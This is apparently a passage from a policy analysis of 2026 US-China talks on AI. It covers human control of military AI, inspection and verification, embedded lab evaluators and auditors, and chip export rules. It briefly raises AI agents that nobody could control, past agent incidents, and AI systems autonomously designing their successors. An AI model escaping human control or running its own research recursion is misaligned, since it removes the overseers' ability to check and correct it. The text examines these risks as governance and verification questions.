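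Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place as planned. Neither AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) nor KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes a separate session, exchange of test methods or working alert channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese readout promised more cooperation on AI, but that there was no major breakthrough.

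The most specific result was an understanding about military AI. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Compliance would be difficult to check because satellite images can't show whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a computer's recommendation.

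The understanding also doesn't cover MAIM's main red line, which is fully autonomous AI research. Humans could approve every military operation while AI systems designed their own successors in a civilian lab. Xi's reported wording was broader. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) relays Xinhua's account that he told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Fully autonomous AI research would be hard to reconcile with that aim, but the aim is too general for either side to verify.

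Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". He had previously argued that regulation would help China win the AI race. KJZZ reports that he did not say what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

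Analysts disagree about how much to expect from the talks. Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese specialist on China, argues in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi wanted to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said after the September summit that its limited results might be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks cooperation is harder because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He still thought the dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

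### What the labs disclose at home

American labs have promised to disclose more to outsiders in their own country. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embed outside evaluators in their companies. On 29 September, leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors. The table compares these commitments with the arrangements between governments. Its last column is partly inferred because few of the terms are public.

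| Arrangement | Who gets the information | What a rival government would learn |
|---|---|---|
| US-China incident channel | The other government | That a serious incident had happened, once the two agree what counts |
| US-China dialogue | The other government | Views on risk, and possibly methods for testing models |
| Embedded evaluators | The evaluators | Whatever they publish with the lab's consent |
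| Auditors under the White House accord | The auditors and the company they audit | Nothing, unless somebody publishes the findings |
| Anthropic's index of AI-led research | Everyone | The same figures as the public |

An embedded evaluator could see almost everything a rival would want to know, including whether AI systems had taken over the research. In principle, the evaluator could tell a foreign government one agreed fact and nothing else. But China would have to trust someone who worked inside an American company at its invitation. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment illustrate this problem.

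Auditors have the narrower task of checking whether a company follows its own security and safety rules. Their findings might reassure the American government, but a lab could pass such an audit while starting a recursion that its rules allowed. Each outsider with inside access is also another person a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit, so labs will probably want to vet outsiders as strictly as staff.

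An open letter in July 2026 called for international tools to pace AI development. Such tools would need to give each government some information about what the other's labs were doing, and the domestic commitments don't provide for that.

### Official views on inspection, spying and sabotage

American officials welcome talks with China but oppose international control. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Trump has said the United States doesn't want to "integrate" its AI development with China's, according to Lianhe Zaobao.

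China's foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue with the United States, but that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Given Kratsios's objection, an international inspectorate like the IAEA would face American resistance from the start, but the objection doesn't clearly rule out bilateral inspections like the INF Treaty's. None of these statements mentions inspecting data centres, and agreeing to discuss risks is a much smaller commitment than admitting inspectors.

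Bessent said Trump and Xi did not discuss a public dispute over alleged Chinese spying when they met. In November American media reported suspicions that a woman connected to Nvidia's chief executive, who has since resigned, was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company or national secrets had been compromised.

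The American government responded by restricting China's access to chips. The new rule took effect on the day the leaders met, and it covers foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The restrictions could slow Chinese projects but may also make them harder to watch. When a Chinese company rents chips abroad, American officials may be able to question the data centre's owner, but they would lose that option if the company moved the work to Huawei chips at home.

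Neither government has said, in its public accounts of these talks, whether it would sabotage a rival's AI project or what it thinks of deterrence by sabotage. Their silence is weak evidence about secret plans, because a state preparing a cyberattack has good reason not to announce it. But *Superintelligence Strategy* calls for the readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, and on the public evidence it isn't. Mazarr recommends that the two governments promise to leave each other's projects alone, but they haven't done that either. The military understanding would require a human to be involved in a major attack on a data centre, but would not prohibit the attack.

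### Whether hardening caused the talks

The order of events fits claim C. Anthropic began its main security work in April, and the two governments agreed to talk in May. OpenAI then also tightened its defences before the incident channel followed in September. But the wider talks on AI risk began in 2023, and a few weeks of work at one lab is unlikely to have stopped Chinese intelligence from watching rival AI projects by May.

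The officials' stated reasons also suggest other explanations. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* lists Bessent's possible topics, which included AI agents that nobody could control, and terrorists or other non-state groups gaining the means to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. The summer's agent incidents had made the first danger concrete. They led OpenAI to harden its systems and probably encouraged the talks too. Warnings from the labs about AI-run research may have encouraged both. Trump may also have announced guardrails because he was under political pressure over a growing number of technology outages in the United States.

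A government that could no longer monitor a rival's labs might keep quiet about it, just as American negotiators refused to say which Soviet telemetry they could read. Officials' silence about lost intelligence is therefore weak evidence against claim C. Their requests are more informative, because a government that had lost this intelligence would have reason to ask for facts about training runs or automated research, and the announced agenda includes neither.

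Anthropic says that no frontier lab can yet keep out spies from the strongest states. The events of 2026 therefore don't show what either government would do if its spies lost access.
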